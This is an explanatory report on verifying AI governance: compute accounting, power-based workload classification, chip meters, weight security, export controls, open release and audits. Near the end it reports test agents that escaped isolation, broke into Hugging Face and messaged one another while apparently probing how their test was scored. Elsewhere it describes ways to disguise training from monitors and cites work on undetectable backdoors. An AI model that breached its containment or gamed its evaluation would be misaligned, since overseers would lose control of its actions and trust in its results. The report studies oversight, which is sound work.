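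A match doesn't prove that the developer did the work, either. The developer could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the supposed data, and the checker would get the same weights by running it. To make this harder, the checker can require starting weights and a data order that the developer didn't choose, and can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it has just processed. Choi and colleagues tried some of these tests in 2023, and in some of their experiments cheating had larger effects than random hardware behaviour did. But the checker can't randomise the data order in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

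*Training Witnesses* (2026) refines the method. The developer keeps a "tape" with short fingerprints of the training state before and after each update. The checker confirms that the state after one update matches the state before the next, and replays recorded updates. The paper proves that a developer who follows the procedure will always pass, but the theorem doesn't cover how often a dishonest developer would fail.

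Re-running also requires a secure site, because the checkpoints and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for training runs and proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Two rival governments would have to agree on who supplies its chips and who guards the building.

### Adding up the computation

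Re-running can confirm a run that the developer declared. To find out whether the cluster did anything else, a checker can compare the total computing the cluster could have done with the total the developer declared, a method called compute accounting.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the declared runs add up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.3 × 10^24 is unaccounted for. The cluster does about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the gap equals about six and a half days of its work. The developer would have to explain the gap, for example with maintenance records or a forgotten experiment.

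The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of 40 per cent utilisation. A cluster that averaged 31 per cent would have needed all 30 days for the declared runs, and its owner would face a false accusation of hiding work. If the cluster averaged 50 per cent, the declared runs took less than 19 days and left over 11 days for other work. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and software.

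They suggest three ways to deal with this, one of which is to assume that every developer is highly efficient. That leaves cheats little room, but a less skilled honest developer would fail the check, so the checker might have to help it improve its software. Another is to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. But the same power can correspond to different amounts of computation, depending on the precision of the numbers, the traffic to memory and the temperature. Meta found that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, so they may do more operations than the model requires.

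The remaining option is to predict the pattern of power use that each declared job should produce and look for hours that don't fit. A developer might compress a job into fewer hours while imitating the expected pattern. It could also fill the gap in the accounts with fictitious work, for example by declaring the same run twice or adding useless calculations to its code. The checker would therefore also have to look for duplicates and inspect the code.

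### Recognising training from the outside

Workload classification is less demanding because it tries only to identify what type of job a chip is doing. A program learns to distinguish training from other work using measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model architectures. That result holds for cooperative cloud customers, who have no reason to disguise their work. In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test against customers who had a reason to disguise theirs.

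Researchers published such tests within months. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) assembled records of 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or as something other than AI, along with 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads for comparison. The records come from measurements available through software, so they are easy to collect, but an operator who controls the software might falsify them. A classifier that detects training from such records could help with customers who split a training run among several cloud companies, because each company could recognise its share as training.

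In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead recorded the power draw of a single H200. (Kulp is also one of Baker's co-authors.) They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, using models that weren't in the classifier's training data. Training was particularly recognisable by the weight update, a step that ordinary inference doesn't include.

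They then acted as a dishonest operator and tried four ways of making training look like inference, producing 680 disguised recordings. They tested each disguise against a detector that had learned only from the other disguises. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training runs for three of the four disguises, and a smaller share for the fourth. The researchers warn that these were not comprehensive attacks. A checker who classified 10,000 chips one by one with 97 per cent accuracy would also get about 300 wrong. Combining readings from many chips should reduce the errors, but an experiment on one chip can't show by how much.

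*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether a chip's electric current matches what its operator declared. The study used an H200 NVL, another version of the chip, and sensing hardware from Amodo Design. With these experiments, power sensors made the clearest practical progress of any part of Baker's plan in 2026. The sensors don't complete the plan, because knowing that a chip is training a model doesn't reveal which model it is, how large it is or whether the rules allow the training.

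Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that makes it easier to classify what chips are being used for. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A model answering questions sends out text, which takes up a few bytes per word. Chips training a model together normally exchange an adjustment for every weight, which comes to 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights. The slow connection would permit the text but obstruct the training. Newer training methods that exchange data less often make this restriction less effective.

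### Meters inside the chip

A meter on the chip would count operations as they happen, making much of this inference from outside unnecessary. Ansari compares three designs.

One design, proposed by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block meters the chip's work against an allowance and can stop an essential part of the chip when the allowance runs out, unless a regulator has issued a new licence. Petrie estimated that a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is exposed on the chip's surface. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

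FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate "guarantee processor" alongside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all the instructions and data going in and out. If someone breaks in, it wipes its secret keys and can disable the chip permanently. Using a single enclosure lets engineers concentrate their defences, but it also leaves an attacker with only one barrier to defeat. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the design would slow the chip down. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed the technology as having no working prototype.

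The cheapest design uses counters that chips already have. The H100 counts its operations, memory use and network traffic to help programmers find faults. Regulators could adapt these counters, but software can access them, and their designers did not build them to stop an owner from falsifying the count. Ansari suggests using them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing the enclosed processor for treaties.

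### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. "Near term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. Some mechanisms appear more than once because their simpler versions are closer to ready.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; classification of cooperative customers' work; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud companies refusing service; export controls; licensing based on reports; controls on chipmaking equipment |
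| Near term | Classification that resists evasion; customer checks; power monitoring specific to AI; location by signal delay; chip registries | Attestation with commercial chips | Limits on networking outside the chip; full controls on chip production |
| Needs research | On-chip metering; tamper-resistant location hardware | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists governments | Off-switches; remote disabling; licensing enforced by the chip |
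| Speculative | | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Networking limits inside the chip |

Nine of the 20 are usable now in some form, but Ansari counts only one of them, physical inspection, as verification. The other eight collect evidence or punish breaches. Ansari took the ratings from published research and chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed. The power experiments, which came later, strengthen the case for classification that resists evasion but don't change the ratings for metering and proof of training.

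Governments that wanted an agreement before the research was finished would have one crude option, proposed by Koopmanschap and Barten: gathering all AI chips into monitored sites. A site's operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, so the site could be shut down as a last resort if monitoring left serious doubt about what the chips were doing. Reliable checks would instead let permitted work continue, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect would make governments more willing to sign.

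## The case for controlling model weights

Cutting the power to a data centre stops the models running there, but their weights stay on disk, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the models on other chips. Some researchers and officials would therefore regulate the weights themselves.

Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and the result is a file of weights. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the file has nearly everything the training produced, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than it took to train it. If a government controlled only chips, it could stop a rival from training a model, but the rival could still obtain one that someone else had trained.

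The weights also shape how a system responds to every instruction. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), a framework for governing agents that can change themselves, points out that editing an agent's written role description changes the instruction, while editing its weights changes what interprets the instruction. A rule about weights can be exact because a licence or court order can name the hash of the file it covers. While one company holds the only copy, it can also refuse customers, add restrictions or withdraw the model.

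An owner controls a model's weights only as long as nobody else has the file. Developers can guard the file against theft, governments can require a licence to export it, and the owner can choose how much access to give.

### Guarding the file

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. They also identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees.

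| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A capable professional | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

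These budgets are small compared with the value of a stolen model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so a state that stole it with a $10 million operation would have spent less than a tenth of that. RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people read them, and harden the software through which employees use them. It judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

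Developers have since described their own protections, some of them in RAND's terms. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended protection from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. These levels are targets, and recommending them doesn't show that the company has met them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights. It said the controls should stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but it excluded state programmes and the most sophisticated insiders, which leaves out the attackers RAND's top two levels are designed to stop.

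Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a file as large as a model's weights slow to steal. Sending 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit hardly affects legitimate customers, because the answers they receive are short pieces of text, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

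Outsiders mostly have to trust a company's claims about how well it protects its model weights, because publishing its defences in full would help thieves. A company can hire a team to try to break in under a confidentiality agreement. If the team fails, that shows only that one team with a certain budget did not get in, which is some evidence for SL3 and very little for SL5.

Each additional organisation that holds a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. Suppose a developer and four cloud partners each have an independent 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in any year. The chance of at least one theft within five years is then 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an assumption. A single theft is enough for the thief to obtain the weights, and better security afterwards doesn't recover them.

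### The American export control that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the United States tried to control model weights by law through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is best known for sorting countries into tiers for chip exports, but it also gave weights their own classification number, 4E091. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control would at first cover closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

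In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* rule (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies controlling model weights by citing assessments by American intelligence and security agencies. According to these assessments, better models could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could lower the barriers to making weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences might give a non-expert instructions for making a weapon and help with problems along the way.

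Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that an exporter would have had to add up the operations used to train a model, including any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). If the total reached 10^26, sending the weights to any country would in principle have required a licence, and BIS would have presumed refusal for most destinations outside a list of allies. An exception would have let companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries send weights without a licence to any country not under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered weights produced in other countries if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American export rules.

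Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If an American company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have needed a licence only until another developer, apparently even a Chinese one, published a model trained with 3 × 10^26.

The exemption makes sense if the aim is to deny rivals something they can't already download. It works less well if the number of training operations is a poor guide to a model's ability. An open model from a more efficient developer might outperform the controlled American model after less training, and the control would remain in force even though it protected nothing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, contains a similar exemption from its security commitments, but compares what the models can do.

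A separate exemption covered companies that built closed models on published weights, provided they added no more than 10^25 training operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was greater. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions for control, so it was writing the rule for future models.

Industry objected immediately, though mainly to the chip provisions. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, who warned that the rule could fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. Ned Finkle, a vice president at Nvidia, argued that the rule would control hardware already found in gaming computers and would not make the country safer.

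The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the decision came amid protests from industry and American allies. None of the Bureau's reasons was specific to model weights, which the announcement didn't mention.

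The control stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026. The National Law Review reports that the rule on remote access to chips then deleted 4E091 and its extension to foreign-made weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives remote access to chips as the reason for the rule and again leaves out weights. The Vanguard USA quotes the rule as stating that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced."

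Nobody found out whether BIS could have caught a breach of its controls on model weights. A smuggled chip has to travel in a crate, but a company can send encrypted weights over the internet, or an employee can carry them through an airport. BIS would have depended on the exporter's own records and whistleblowers.

BIS is still concerned with who receives models, but it now addresses this through chip controls. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule can require a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the exporter has reason to know that one of the data centre's customers trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. This applies even if the customer is from a country with no restrictions. BIS can therefore stop a physical shipment, but this doesn't retrieve a model that the customer has already delivered.

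### From closed service to open download

The company that trained a model makes most of the decisions about access to its weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model through a website or let other companies' software call it. It can also let approved researchers download the weights, let anyone download them, or publish the training data and code as well.

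A developer that hosts the model can read requests, ban a user and correct a fault for everyone at once, but it can't do any of this with a copy that someone else downloads. Garrido-Merchán therefore counts granting or withholding weights as a means of governance in its own right, alongside licences. Withholding weights has a practical advantage over licensing them, since people who don't have the file can't use it in ways a licence would forbid.

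Licences for open weights vary widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August under Apache 2.0. Both licences permit almost any use. Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter: they forbid several uses, including military ones, and require companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

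The 700-million-user term in Meta's Llama licence is easy to enforce because only a handful of companies are that large, and they sell public products and have lawyers. The ban on military use is much harder to enforce. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for intelligence work on an early Llama model. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the tool off, and a lawsuit in China was unlikely to succeed.

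Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program sets them rather than a human author. Without copyright, a licence is only a contract. It binds the people who accepted it, but perhaps not someone who got the weights from a friend.

### Safeguards that survive further training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and can add filters to hosted models. People who download a model run it without those filters and can train it further. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are built into the weights and persist through later training.

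In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) build simulated attacks into a model's training. They simulate someone training the model on a forbidden subject, measure how much the attacker gains, and adjust the original weights so that the same effort would gain less. The adjustment also penalises any loss of ordinary ability. They reported that after many rounds the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training, though the protected models did somewhat worse at unrelated tasks.

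In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published a stronger result in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but they still recommend combining the method with other defences. Their models are less than a hundredth of the size of a trillion-weight model, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

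People with enough skill and computing power can still remove safeguards of this kind, but regulators can use the tests because the number of training steps a safeguard withstands roughly measures what an attacker must spend. A rule could require an open model to withstand a stated amount of hostile training, and several laboratories could repeat the test on the published weights without the developer's help. Regulators would need to revise that amount regularly as attackers' methods improved and computing became cheaper.

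### What an inspector can learn from the file

If two rival governments agreed to lock away a dangerous model, an inspector at the developer's data centre could confirm that a file is that model by checking its hash against the one in the agreement. But a slightly edited copy would have a different hash, so the agreement would also need to define which variants count as the same model.

The match doesn't show how the model will behave, either. Nobody can predict that by reading a trillion numbers, so inspectors have to run the model and watch. Tallam rates each layer of a self-modifying agent by how often it changes, how strongly it affects behaviour and how hard it is to undo, then divides by how visible it is. Weights score highest for difficulty, at 0.90, mainly because they are so hard to inspect and restore. Stored memories score 0.61, and the agent's written description of itself scores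 only 0.02, since anyone can read it and restore an earlier version. Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that full access to a model's weights will reveal everything in them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) studied a dishonest trainer who hides a trigger that changes a model's output. They proved that, for certain simple types of model, an inspector with all the weights and the training data could not find the trigger with any practical test. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover today's large language models.

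The inspector's hardest task is to establish that no other copy of the weights exists. Watching the developer delete the file proves only that one copy was deleted, since a backup could be in another building or on a drive in someone's safe. Counting files can't reveal an extra copy, whereas counting chips can reveal that some are missing, because a chip can only be in one place.

Inspectors can look for indirect signs of a hidden copy. Access logs may show who read the file, and a device that hashes everything leaving the cluster, such as the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, would leave evidence of a large transfer. Attestation might eventually show which weights a declared service is using. Running a hidden copy also requires chips, so checks on chips make it less useful. But logs and devices cover only the period after inspectors set them up, so they would not reveal a copy made earlier.

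### The argument over open release

In February 2023, Meta offered the first version of Llama to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped distribute them, but people who already had the weights could keep and share them. A company that publishes its weights on purpose accepts the same loss of control from the first day.

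Supporters of open release think the benefits justify giving up control of the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open release gives more people access to AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. With an open model, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a university in a country that American companies don't serve can still do research.

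The other main benefit of open weights is outside scrutiny. Researchers can study the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time. Open weights also allow checking by many independent parties better than any other form of access to weights. Anyone can compare hashes to confirm that two copies are identical, and unconnected laboratories can test the same file without the developer knowing.

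It is less certain how far openness spreads power. Garrido-Merchán lists the shortage of computing power and "openwashing" among the limits on shared ownership of AI. Openwashing is when a company calls a model open but withholds much of what others would need to rebuild it. People who download the weights can adapt the model, but most could not afford to train its successor, so they depend on the developer to release it.

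Opponents of open release emphasize that released weights cannot be recalled. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that for some future models the risk of extreme harm could outweigh the benefits of release, and that developers could provide many of the same benefits in other ways, such as by giving outside researchers special access. Scrutiny is also less useful when nobody can act on all of its findings. If a researcher discovers that a hosted model gives useful help with a weapon, the company can restrict the model that day. If the model is open, the company can publish a corrected version, but the people most interested in the weapon will keep the old one.

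Much of the disagreement is about how much harm an open model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should compare that harm with what people can already do using search engines and existing software, and found that most studies of misuse hadn't done this properly. The added harm varies by field. Defenders can use an open model to find and repair flaws in their own software, which offsets some of the help it gives to hackers. Biological threats can't be countered as quickly, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

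In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open models for signs of danger but not restrict them yet. Monitoring can justify limits on later releases, but published weights can't be recalled, so the most important evidence has to come before publication. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to produce such evidence before releasing gpt-oss. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered and rated below its "High" danger level, and it added little to what other open models could do. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results, which came from its own tests.

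## The case for testing models and auditing their developers

OpenAI could not have used the size of gpt-oss's file or the amount of its training to determine how much the model would help an attacker. Most rules on advanced AI are ultimately about what a model can do, so advocates of evaluation would base the rules on tests and use checks on chips and weights as support.

### Measuring what the rule is about

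Training compute is only a stand-in for ability, and developers can increase one without the other. Ansari cites four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a good test of the ability would detect it in both models.

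Several independent parties can also run the same test. A university, a government institute and a private laboratory can put the same questions to a model and compare scores. To start, they need only the same access as a paying customer.

Customers' access is limited, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. (Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits.) Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. Publishing everything wouldn't solve this, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret others. Accountants have long dealt with the same difficulty by reading a company's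 private books and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

An audit in this sense goes beyond testing a model to examine its developer: whether it ran the tests it described, whether anyone acted on the results, and how its staff use models that the public never sees. Suppose outside testers approve a model with its safety filters on, while employees use the same model internally with the filters off. The test result is correct, but it is weak evidence of the company's risk. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this mistake of treating one part of a system as if it represented the whole.

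### What the laws require

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents leave that unclear. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. If the developer refuses access or breaks its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Commission decides when to use these powers, and a developer can release a model that no one else has tested.

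From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. The act's main duties, including the audit, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. California and New York have similar rules on transparency and incident reports, but only Illinois requires an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

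The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may forbid it to take notes or make copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also get a redacted copy, so officials may have to accept the developer's judgement about what to black out. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

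The audit mainly checks whether the developer wrote a safety framework and followed it. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities in that framework, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to test any models. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore get a good report.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and a developer breaking its own framework. Even for the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. A bad audit result also doesn't take the model off the market.

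California has taken a voluntary approach. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to draw up criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown the agency they have the necessary expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The law gives these auditors no right of access, so they will see only what their contract with the developer allows. The developer may pay them at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. If an auditor misrepresents its work or has a serious conflict of interest, the agency can consider ending its designation.

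The risk of a lawsuit may be a developer's main reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone claims that a model caused harm, a court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813, though the audit doesn't decide the case. Nobody has settled those standards yet. An earlier draft of the bill would have created a state commission to write them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law instead has working groups, whose members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

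California's second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits it covers, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the enacted law does not include that ban. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction, because an auditor who hopes to join a company soon has a reason to judge it leniently.

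The White House has relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and an auditor can't use it to force a company to open its records. Illinois lets developers comply with its Act by meeting equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits, so a voluntary accord probably wouldn't qualify.

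### How much an auditor can establish

Under any of these arrangements, an auditor might spend three weeks questioning a model or three years inside the company, and a reader who sees only "audited" can't tell which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. The forecasts in the table date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

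| Level | Typical access | Rough cost | Forecast readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with partial access to the model's internals, sample training logs, computing records and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Systems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
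| AAL-3, high | Years with full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, with hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new methods of evasion |

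At the first level, an auditor could report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but would be taking the company's word for much of the background, including whether the company had other models. At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare its written policy with what staff describe in interviews. They also check that the model they examine is the one customers use.

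A third-level auditor could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but it would need the compute accounting that advocates of chip governance want, and that accounting isn't yet reliable. Testing can start without checks on hardware, but it can't rule out that the company is hiding another model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The Illinois requirement to provide "reasonably necessary" material could support an AAL-2 audit, but a developer might argue that it requires less. Either way, Illinois would fall short of AAL-3, because that level requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

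An annual audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers often change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the assumptions it depends on, and that its conclusions lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review. Automated checks would cover whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of the publicly available service.

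### Evaluators inside the company

Placing evaluators inside the company is another way to keep up with these changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch the company decide whether to train or release a model, while ordinary testers usually get a nearly finished model. This resembles AAL-3, in which auditors review such decisions as they happen.

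Both companies made these commitments voluntarily in September 2026, and neither would break a law by ending the arrangement. The commitments aren't evidence that an evaluator has started work. To judge whether a company has kept its promise, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, which systems they can see, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's consent.

An investigation in August 2026 gives some idea of what evaluators could learn with inside access. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated independently, and OpenAI and the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents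 seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could detect an intrusion on its own, but it could hardly have reconstructed the agents' messages to one another inside OpenAI's systems. Findings like METR's depend on the developer keeping detailed records and letting outsiders read them. Because the agents were in an internal test, an audit limited to products on sale would have missed the incident. Illinois will require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but the developers will write those summaries themselves.

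### Making a test result checkable

Even when an outside test is careful, readers have to trust the people who ran it. Developers don't want to give testers their weights, and testers want to keep their questions secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that two rival governments evaluating each other's models would have to confirm that they had the right model, protect both sides' secrets and make sure the test was effective. Cryptography can help with the first two tasks.

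Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype around a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip. It works roughly like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions. A published hash commits them to that version, so nobody can swap in an easier test later.
2. The sealed environment starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement that the key belongs to that software.
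3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The environment decrypts both, takes their hashes, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to the two hashes, and the environment publishes it in a public log.

An auditor can test a model in a sealed environment that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Anyone can later confirm the model's score on that test. A company can also serve the model from a second sealed environment that loads only weights with the same hash. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it, so users know that the score applies to the version they are using.

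The prototype is slow and expensive to run. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, because the sealed environment they chose couldn't use AI chips. On 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, the system handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an AI chip without a sealed environment. At those speeds, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days instead of less than an hour and a half. It would cost $58 instead of $1.20, or about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from the ordinary processors, since the sealed environment itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using AI chips with built-in protection could bring the total down to about five times the normal cost.

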